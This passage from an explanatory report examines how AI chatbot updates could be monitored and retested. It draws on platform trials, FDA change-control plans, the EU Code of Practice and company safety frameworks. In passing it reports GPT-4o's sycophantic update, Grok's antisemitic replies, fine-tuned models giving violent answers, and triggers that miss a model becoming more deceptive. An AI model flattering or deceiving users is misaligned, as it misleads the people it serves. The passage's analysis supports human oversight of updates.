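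STAMPEDE, one of FDA's examples, compared standard hormone treatment for prostate cancer with several combinations of treatments, and researchers could drop the weaker ones after interim analyses. In PREVAIL II, a trial of Ebola treatments, researchers could add new drugs and replace the standard care in the control arm with any drug that proved effective. ICH's draft has no separate section on platform trials, and a commenter in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* asks ICH to recognize them explicitly.

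This design fits AI updates better than other adaptive trials do. Each version is an arm, an update adds a new arm, and the provider can keep some users on a reference version as the shared control. Each arm has its own record, so monitors don't have to assume that two versions are the same treatment.

The provider has to assign users to versions at random. Many businesses choose to stay on an old snapshot, but they may make a poor control group. A bank that fixes its model version for two years probably has different users, tasks and safeguards from a company that always takes the latest one, and those differences could be larger than any effect of the update.

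### A doubling that the update did not cause

Suppose reviewers read 50,000 conversations with a chatbot in January and find 20 serious harms. Over the spring, more of its users are ill and ask about medicines, and by June the rate of harm has doubled. The provider then releases an update that has no effect on safety, but keeps a randomly chosen half of its users on the old version.

| Version and month | Conversations read | Serious harms | Harms per thousand |
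|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, January | 50,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Old version, June | 50,000 | 40 | 0.8 |
| New version, June | 50,000 | 40 | 0.8 |

The new version looks twice as harmful as the old version did in January, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 1.3% of the time. But when both versions are compared in June, there is no difference. A board that had only the January data for comparison might order the provider to withdraw a harmless update.

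The error can also hide a dangerous update. If the change in users had halved the rate of harm and the update had doubled it, the new version's rate would have matched January's. Only a comparison with the group on the old version, which would have had half as many harms, would have shown the problem.

A concurrent control shows whether the update caused the increase in harm. The board still needs an absolute limit on harm, because people are being harmed twice as often as in January, whichever version they use.

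A comparison with a control group can mislead if the group's share of users changes during the comparison. ICH warns that trials that shift patients towards the treatment that is doing better can produce false results when patients or their care also change over time. A staged rollout can have the same problem. Suppose the old and new versions both cause harm in 4 of every 10,000 conversations in January and 8 of every 10,000 in June. Reviewers read 100,000 conversations in each month, with 50% from the new version in January and 90% in June. They will find 92 harms in the new version's 140,000 conversations and 28 in the old version's 60,000. The combined rates make the new version look 41% more harmful, although the two versions had identical rates in each month.

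Analysts can avoid this by comparing the versions within each month and then combining the results, as the fixed-weight formula does. Uber's rollout design avoids it by keeping the two groups equal in size until the last step.

### Can January's data still help?

When a new drug joins a platform trial, researchers can compare it with only the control patients who enrolled after it joined, or with every control patient since the trial began. Statisticians disagree about the second option. Using earlier controls can make a trial smaller and faster, and fewer new patients have to receive the standard treatment. But the earlier patients may differ from the later ones in ways that nobody measured, which could bias the comparison.

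In the chatbot example, adding January's data to the control group gives 60 harms in 100,000 conversations, which makes the harmless update look a third worse than the old version. The added data shrinks the margin of error on the comparison by only about 9%. Even an unlimited supply of old conversations could not shrink it by more than 29%, because the uncertainty from the new version's 40 harms would remain.

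Adding old data helps more when few users stay on the old version. If reviewers had read only 5,000 conversations from the control group in June, they would have found about four harms. Adding January's data would halve the margin of error but would also make the update look 83% worse. So providers will be most tempted to use old data when the concurrent control group is small, which is also when those data can mislead them most. It is better to keep more users on the old version for a few weeks.

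Some statisticians propose correcting the earlier data for the change over time. This requires a third version that was in use in both periods. If that version caused 0.5 harms per thousand conversations in January and 1.0 in June, the analyst could infer that conditions had become twice as dangerous and double the old version's January rate to match. Without a third version, the only evidence of the trend is the old version's own June results, which the analyst already has as a control, so the January data add nothing.

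The correction assumes that the change in users affected every version equally. That is doubtful if one version can browse the web and another can't, or if one handles medical questions especially badly. For a safety decision, the concurrent comparison should come first, with any analysis that uses earlier data shown separately.

### Digital treatments that keep changing

Health researchers faced this problem before chatbots were common, because websites and apps for conditions such as depression also change during a trial. In *Continuous Evaluation of Evolving Behavioral Intervention Technologies* (2013), David Mohr and colleagues argued that a conventional trial can take years, which is too slow for products that have to keep up with new technology.

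The proposed system, CEEBIT, would run for as long as a clinic or an app store offered the apps. New apps, or new versions of old ones, could enter at any time, and the system would remove those with worse outcomes. The organisers have to define the outcome, how they assign users to apps, and when an app counts as inferior. The apps can change as long as those definitions stay the same. CEEBIT therefore resembles a platform trial with no end date, and combines an app's first evaluation with the monitoring that follows its release.

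*Trials of Intervention Principles* (2015), also led by Mohr, argues that freezing an app during a trial leaves its defects unfixed, and that the app may be out of date by the time the results appear. It recommends keeping only the principle behind the treatment fixed and testing that principle while developers continue to improve the software. In a trial of an insomnia app, for example, the principle might be that people sleep better if they limit their time in bed. Developers could redesign the sleep diary or fix faulty reminders, but could not replace the method with relaxation exercises.

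This approach suits questions about benefit, because the principle is supposed to produce the benefit regardless of the interface. It suits safety less well, because harm can come from details of the implementation. Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 came from three lines of instructions, and Claude's faults that summer came from servers. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single principle comparable to limiting time in bed. "Refuse to help with violence" is the provider's goal, and each new version may achieve it to a different degree.

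CEEBIT is the better model for safety monitoring, but it would be slow to detect rare harms. A trial that measures depression in every user needs about 175 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference (0.3 standard deviations). Detecting a doubling of serious harm from 0.4 to 0.8 per thousand conversations takes about 59,000 conversations with each version. CEEBIT could compare versions on common problems, such as bad medical advice or unnecessary refusals, within weeks, but the rarest harms would need the continuous count across all versions.

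Designers of AI tool trials also have to decide what to hold fixed. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools allowed and the rest without. The developers chose their own tools, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial tested the effect of allowing AI tools in general. Because METR chose at random which tasks allowed AI, the comparison with unaided work was fair even though the tools differed. But the overall result is an average across the tools and does not show how either model performed alone. A safety trial designed this way could miss one bad version among several good ones.

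### Changes that nobody planned

An adaptive trial usually chooses among options that existed when it began. In the vaccine trial, the researchers had all three dose formulations before the first volunteer enrolled. A platform trial may add a drug that did not exist at the start, but the drug then stays the same, and its results apply only to that drug. ICH explicitly excludes unplanned design changes from its draft.

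Chatbot updates are mostly unplanned in this sense. When monitoring begins, nobody knows what the tenth update will contain, and engineers may write it in response to harms found through monitoring. No rule for adaptive trials can make evidence about the ninth version count as evidence about the tenth.

A provider can still plan how to handle an update before it knows what the update will be. It could commit to keeping a tenth of its users on the previous version for four weeks, and publish its definition of serious harm, the comparison it will use and the result that would make it withdraw the new version. It could also set one error budget for all of a year's updates. These commitments resemble what FDA expects in the plan for an adaptive trial, and they would make it much harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the data.

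The FDA does not expect sponsors to consult it before an unplanned change if the delay would endanger patients. Likewise, a provider that discovers a dangerous fault should fix it at once for everyone, including the control group. It should record the date of the fix and treat the repaired system in each group as a new version, because the control group no longer uses the original system.

Accidental changes are harder to handle. If a server fault makes both versions more harmful, the difference between them may stay the same, so the concurrent comparison would miss the fault. The board therefore also has to watch the control group's rate of harm. If the fault affects only the servers that run the new version, the comparison will detect it, but engineers may waste days looking for the cause in the model.

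## How do change-control plans for medical devices work, and would they suit general-purpose AI?

In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to FDA for any change to an authorised medical device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model on new data is often such a change. *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI after release, reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers in the EU often do the same because of the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. A locked model does not learn from use and may become less accurate as patients and treatments change.

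In a change-control plan, the manufacturer describes certain future changes and the tests each one must pass when it applies to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another submission.

### From discussion paper to law

The FDA proposed such plans for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, after trying the approach on some genetic sequencing tests. A manufacturer would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device, based on what it intended the algorithm to become. A separate protocol would set out the data and procedures for making those changes safely.

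FDA authorised the first change-control plans as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law for all medical devices in December 2022. FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). FDA's summary of the 2025 version describes the same three parts as before.

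The final guidance limits changes to a device's purpose more strictly than the 2019 paper did. In 2019, FDA thought a plan might allow a tool that spots early signs of a disease to become one that helps make a definitive diagnosis. The law and the final guidance require the device to keep its intended use. FDA also believes it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would stay safe after most changes to the conditions or patients it is meant for.

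### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether engineers or software will make them, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes, each linked to a test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

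The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers the collection of new data and the separation of training data from test data, which should generally come from different hospitals.
- Retraining covers how engineers will produce the new version.
- Performance evaluation covers the tests and the results the new version must reach.
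- Update procedures cover the release itself, notice to users and, where relevant, monitoring of the device in use.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the assessment should compare the device after each change with the device before any changes, and consider the combined effect of all the changes. This gives some protection against many small losses adding up.

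Plans are optional. FDA reviews a plan together with the device and may authorise the device alone if the manufacturer does not fix problems with the plan. Changing an authorised plan generally requires a new submission.

### Changes outside the plan

The webinar illustrates the limits with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes with an imaging drug. Its plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If a retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the manufacturer can release it and record the change. The plan doesn't cover a new dose of the drug, so that would need a new submission.

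A manufacturer can't use the plan to release an update that fails its tests. It may keep the old version, and FDA does not treat skipping a planned change as a breach. Releasing the failed update would probably require a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without one generally breaks the law, and FDA can seize the devices or seek a court order.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA will consider plans for automatic model updates, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far those updates can go.

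FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users in the labelling that the device has a change-control plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed, the data behind the change, the device's current performance and how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. A public summary should cover the planned changes, the test methods and the required results, but not trade secrets. Most of this is advice, but the law allows FDA to require labelling and performance standards, as well as notices when a device does not work as intended.

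### An example: retraining a scan-reading tool

Suppose an invented tool flags adults' head scans that may show bleeding, so that a radiologist reads them first. It flags 92% of scans with bleeding and correctly clears 90% of the others. All its training scans came from three hospitals, and the manufacturer wants to add data from others. FDA authorises a plan with this protocol:

| Component | What the manufacturer commits to |
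|---|---|
| Data management | Training scans may come from up to ten new hospitals. Five other hospitals supply 2,000 test scans, half of them with bleeding, which the engineers never see. |
| Retraining | Engineers retrain the model at most once a year, with the same design and the same type of scan. |
| Performance evaluation | The original and new versions read the same test scans. For both sensitivity and specificity, a 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than two percentage points. |
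| Update procedures | The new version runs unseen beside the old one for a month. Hospitals then receive its test results and a release date, and the old version stays available. |

The retrained model flags 930 of the 1,000 scans with bleeding, compared with 920 for the original. It catches 25 bleeds that the original missed and misses 15 that the original caught. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −0.2 to +2.2 points, so the model passes.

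The update does worse on the scans without bleeding, correctly clearing 885 instead of 900. It corrects 20 of the original's false alarms but adds 35 new ones. The update fails because the interval for the change in specificity, from −3.0 points to just below zero, does not rule out a loss of more than two points.

A hospital might accept 15 more false alarms in exchange for 10 more detected bleeds. The manufacturer can make that argument to FDA in a new submission, but it can't change the limit after seeing the result. It could also retrain the model and try again. The plan should say how many attempts it may make and when it needs new test scans. The manufacturer would need a new submission to have the tool read children's scans, however well the model performed.

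### Evidence from a real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under an authorised plan. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used the scan alone. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

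The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to ten points on each measure. Version 2 passed, and would have passed even with a limit of two points. Still, ten points is a generous margin when sensitivity starts at 41%, because a new version could pass while missing almost a quarter of the patients that version 1 detects. The plan also required version 2 to meet the minimum results set for the original study, which gave some further protection.

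The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The paper reports a p-value of 1.00, but that compares how many patients each version flagged (63 for both), not how often each was right.

This is reasonable evidence that the update did not reduce accuracy, but some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018. Results from the same patients also supported the original authorisation. Reusing their records once is defensible because neither version was trained on them, but the results would become less trustworthy with each further version tested on them. One study by a manufacturer cannot show how well plans work in general. The total of 1,500 authorised devices includes those without plans, so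 it does not show how widely manufacturers use plans.

### Monitoring devices in use

A change-control plan covers deliberate changes, but a device can also get worse while its software stays the same. FDA's adverse-event database does not capture gradual decline because nobody has to report it, according to *AEGIS*. In September 2025, FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

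FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other open-ended output, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring methods under consideration: repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for declining performance. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

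Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation, strongly supports this exchange in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It argues that a study before release tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Monitoring does catch common failures, but it is slow to find rare ones, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. If clinicians reviewed 500 conversations in a month and found no serious errors, they could conclude only that such errors probably occur in fewer than about 1 in 170 conversations.

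FDA may not go through with the idea. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA's paper had drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice by autumn 2026.

### What would transfer to general-purpose AI

AI providers could adopt much of this method without waiting for a regulator. A provider that has published the results a new version must achieve can't quietly lower them to release one it has already built. Listing the permitted changes also makes unlisted changes easier to notice. A company that updates its chatbot every two or three weeks can't wait for a full outside review each time, but reviewers could examine one plan thoroughly and then check that the company follows it.

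The main obstacle is that a general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use. Fibresolve's engineers made a large technical change by adding a new neural network, but the product could still give only a positive or negative answer about one disease. Sensitivity and specificity, checked in enough kinds of patient, cover most of the ways that answer can be wrong. A chatbot can write almost anything on any subject. FDA acknowledges in its 2026 paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical. Lenz adds that the paper does not explain how a manufacturer should set the required results for such a device.

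Change-control plans could suit narrow products that use language models, because how freely a product can act matters more than which kind of model it uses. In December 2025, FDA cleared a device from UpDoc. According to Innolitics, a language model in the device holds the conversation, but a fixed protocol makes the decisions, under a clinician's supervision. A plan could suit this device well because the protocol limits what a new model could change. A plan could also suit a model that only sorts customer complaints into ten categories.

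Plans also require manufacturers to foresee their changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that this is often impossible for innovative medical AI. It is even harder for developers of general-purpose models, who may discover what a training run has changed only after it ends.

Many companies build products on models they do not control. In a committee paper from November 2024, FDA noted that generative devices may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often", which may not be medical devices themselves. Even if a hospital software company writes an excellent plan for its own changes, its supplier can still make a change that the plan doesn't cover. The 2026 paper raises the question of whether contracts and technical controls could help. FDA also suggests that suppliers might voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments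 to give notice of updates. Device makers could then cite these filings in their submissions. The filings would help little unless suppliers kept those commitments, and Facchini found no promise of stability or advance notice in the providers' contracts.

Innolitics proposes testing the device every night to catch a supplier's unannounced changes. A test that used 500 new cases a night and was set to give about one false alarm a year would have an 80% chance each night of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 91%. Smaller falls would take longer to confirm, and the test would miss a change in rare harms. Nightly testing would be a sensible addition to a fixed snapshot, but not a replacement for one.

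A medical device plan is binding because the FDA can reject it beforehand and punish departures from it afterwards. In many places, companies can release a chatbot without authorisation. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for changes that a provider has defined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how much detail is needed. Elsewhere, an independent monitoring board could review a provider's plan and publish any departures from it. This would be weaker than legal authorisation but better than letting the provider rewrite its plan whenever an update fails.

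### A plan for a chatbot's system prompt

System prompt changes are among the better candidates for a change-control plan because anyone can read the exact change, the provider can reverse it within minutes, and the weights stay the same. The following draft plan is illustrative.

| Part | What the plan could contain |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Wording about the length, layout and language of answers, and descriptions of existing tools. At most one release every four weeks. |
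| Excluded changes | Instructions about refusals, self-harm, medical advice, children or politics, and any instruction to imitate the user's tone. Any change to weights, filters, tools or routing. |
| Data management | Hidden test conversations, some of them long, taken partly from recent use. The people who write the prompt never see them. |
| Drafting (in place of retraining) | A record of every draft the team tests. The final draft faces new questions. |
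| Performance evaluation | Tests with each new line removed in turn, and with all of them together. The refusal rate for harmful requests may be no more than half a percentage point below that of a fixed reference version. Separate limits apply to flattery and missing safety warnings. |
| Update procedures | Two people approve the release. A tenth of users keep the old prompt for four weeks. The provider publishes the date and the changed lines, and software checks every hour that the live prompt matches the approved one. |
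| Impact assessment | The likely harms of each change, such as a short answer that omits a warning, and the combined effect of all changes since the reference version. |

The half-point limit would require about 12,300 replies from each version, far too many for people to grade every month, so the provider would probably use another language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change-control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. Judges from different model families may also make the same errors. The article proposes independent clinical evaluation of any medical update that a judge has helped to select. For the chatbot, graders who do not know which version wrote each reply could grade a random sample, plus every reply on which the judge's decision changed between versions.

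This plan would have prohibited the changes to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025. But the May change bypassed xAI's existing review, so a written plan helps only if the software blocks unapproved prompts. In July, old instructions returned by accident, and an hourly check could have caught them much sooner.

Anthropic's 2026 instruction to limit the length of Claude Code's replies is a harder case, because the draft plan would permit it. The plan requires line-by-line tests before release because Anthropic eventually found the problem that way. These tests could still miss a harm that appears only in unusual conversations, so the provider would also need the continuous count.

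### What a plan for new weights could not contain

In a change-control plan for new weights, the provider could describe the purpose of the training, such as reducing coding errors, and the data it meant to use. But however well it drafted the plan, it could not reliably list the behaviours that would change. A plan that required only coding tests after training on coding data would have missed the violent answers that some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models gave after training on insecure code.

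The provider could promise minimum scores for every hazard it knew about, but not for one that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would probably have met the requirements of a plan written a month earlier. OpenAI might have stopped the update by adding a rule that serious doubts among its expert testers would block a release. But that rule would have depended on people judging the finished model, and a change-control plan is meant to remove the need for such judgement on each update.

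If a provider wrote the impact assessment before training, it would also have to guess what new abilities the model would have. The provider could set a limit on measured abilities and stop the release if the new model exceeded it, but this works only for abilities the provider already knows how to measure.

For these reasons, each new set of weights should go through a full safety assessment even if the provider has a change-control plan, whereas FDA's plans let an update go ahead without a new assessment. Testers should be free to look for problems that the plan does not mention. The plan could still commit the provider to a release procedure, including the tests it will run, the minimum results, a gradual rollout and a working copy of the old version to return to.

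## Which updates must be retested under current rules and company policies?

The main laws and company policies on advanced AI require a provider to disclose an update, retest the system or reassess its risks when certain conditions, called triggers, are met. They do not require a full safety assessment after every update. A trigger can depend on a schedule, the amount of new training, the model's measured capabilities or the part of the system that changed.

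| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A new risk report every six months | A harmful update released just after the last report |
| Size of training | Further training that uses a third as much computing as the original | Small amounts of training with broad effects, and changes to prompts, filters or tools |
| Measured capability | A large rise in scores on tests of hacking skill | A model that is no more capable but more willing to cause harm |
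| Component changed | The chatbot gains a web browser | Changes to a part that the rule does not list |

Many rules combine several of these. Many apply only to "material" or "substantial" changes, and Abraham and Bucknall object that the rules rarely define such words by clear thresholds for behaviour. Without those thresholds, the provider has to decide whether its own update counts.

### The EU's Code of Practice

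The most detailed rules on updates are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do not sign must show this in some other way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

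The Code has two levels of testing. The provider runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, throughout a model's life. It chooses the trigger points for these tests and justifies them in its safety framework. The trigger points can depend on time, training, the number of users or the tools the model can reach. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

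Every model needs a full assessment before its first release, and another when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for calling the model's risks acceptable. Examples in Measure 7.6 include further post-training (training that follows the main training run), new tools, more computation per answer and a material change in how people use the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

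In its report on the model, the provider must also list conditions under which its case would no longer hold. Unlike a change-control plan, which identifies changes that don't require a new assessment, this list identifies those that do. A precise list would leave the provider less room to decide after the fact that an update was immaterial.

The provider need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Even so, a full assessment is slow. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, which is longer than the average gap between updates.

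A provider may also learn that its case has weakened even though it has changed nothing, for example because someone publishes a new attack. It then only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time".

For its most capable models on the market, a provider must send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. At the average pace, about ten updates would fall between two reports. The provider can skip a report in three cases:

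- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.
- The provider will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

These duties all concern systemic risk. Providers must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as harm to public mental health. An update that made a chatbot's medical advice slightly worse would probably not require a new assessment.

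### What counts as "similarly safe or safer"?

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider compare a model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. To qualify, it must meet three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on short capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
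- The provider knows of no difference, such as weaker safeguards or a new tendency, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The provider of a qualifying model does not have to publish a summary of its report or use outside evaluators for that risk. The provider must still identify the risks and run the short tests.

The scores measure what a model can do, so a lower score counts as safer. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that knows less about them is less able to help someone build one. It works less well for a tendency such as deception, because a weaker model can still be more deceptive. The third condition covers tendencies, but only known ones, so it would miss a problem like the sycophancy that OpenAI overlooked in GPT-4o.

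The test could also allow many small losses to add up, as in bio-creep, if each new model served as the reference for the next. Appendix 2.1 makes this difficult by requiring that a reference model has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and that the AI Office has received its report.

Suppose model A meets these conditions and model B qualifies as similarly safe to A. The provider may then skip parts of the full assessment for B. If A later loses its status as a reference, the provider must find another reference or complete the parts it skipped. This implies that B's assessment was incomplete. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, so model C should be compared with A instead of B.

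That is the more natural reading, but the Code does not state it outright. A provider could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions is complete. The AI Office could settle the question by ruling that a model assessed under an exemption cannot serve as a reference.

Another weakness is that models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, provided there is no good reason to think their risks are unacceptable. US law gave a similar advantage to surgical meshes sold before 1976. The exception should matter less over time, because new leading models will outscore those from 2025 and so fail the comparison.

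The other weakness is the deadline. When a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the missing assessments. During that time, people could keep using a model whose main evidence of safety was its similarity to one that no longer counts as safe.

### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

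Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA change-control plan, but the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

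The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. The modification must use more than one third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is more than 10²⁵ operations.

Fine-tuning that used 1% as much computing as the original model's training would fall far below this threshold. Yet the experiments with insecure code show that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Abraham and Bucknall add that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system around the model. The original provider keeps its duties regardless of the threshold, because the Commission treats that provider's later versions as part of the same model's lifecycle.

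### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe which tests to repeat after a substantial modification.

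The larger developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. This gives them much freedom, though a developer that publishes a clear rule can be held to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the California and EU requirements, does not define a substantially modified model. It gives examples of changes that would require a new report under the EU rules, such as post-training that materially changes capabilities, but no numerical limits.

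New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to the California law, so a developer's own judgement is likely to affect which updates must be retested there too.

### Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds

Some companies have had triggers of their own for longer than these laws have existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its plan for managing catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met this description in either of two ways:

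- Its results on automated tests in risky subjects matched a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Models below both limits needed no further testing, unless the executive responsible for the policy decided otherwise. Anthropic measured the second limit in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements.

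The rule also covered small gains that added up, because each new model was compared with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Three successive updates that each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6 would together exceed the limit. But both limits concerned capability, so a new system prompt or a weaker filter would not have counted towards either.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had similar numbers. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. A February 2025 revision replaced these numbers with a general aim of regular testing, plus tests of models that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

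Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

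Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose main catastrophic risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

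The condition for internal models concerns risk, whereas the one for public models concerns capability. So a public update that made Claude more willing to deceive people, but no more capable, would not by itself require a separate analysis.

Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with what the last Risk Report described, or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next one, so outsiders might not learn of a loosened filter for months. A Risk Report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so an update released just after that date might not be covered for about seven months. New models also come with system cards, which fill part of this gap.

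### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. The examples include:

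- every leading model that OpenAI plans to release
- new features or other changes in deployment that make the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability.

An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If a model has not reached the "High" capability threshold, its fine-tuned, compressed or smaller versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant capability gain.

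The condition about unexpected gains works only if OpenAI runs at least a short capability test on every update, because a company that skips the test when it expects no gain will not find an unexpected one. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model. The Code of Practice makes lighter tests at suitable trigger points a firm commitment.

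The two documents also differ on the six-monthly report. Under the Code, a provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI will consider it unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, and its document does not mention tendencies or tools. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that had become more manipulative without becoming more capable might not need a new report. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, so the full version for the AI Office may be stricter.

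The *Preparedness Framework* took effect nine days before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It would probably not have required a full review of that update, because flattery is not among the capabilities it tracks and OpenAI handles persuasion risks through other policies. The company has since promised to check for such problems separately.

### The companies' case against retesting every update

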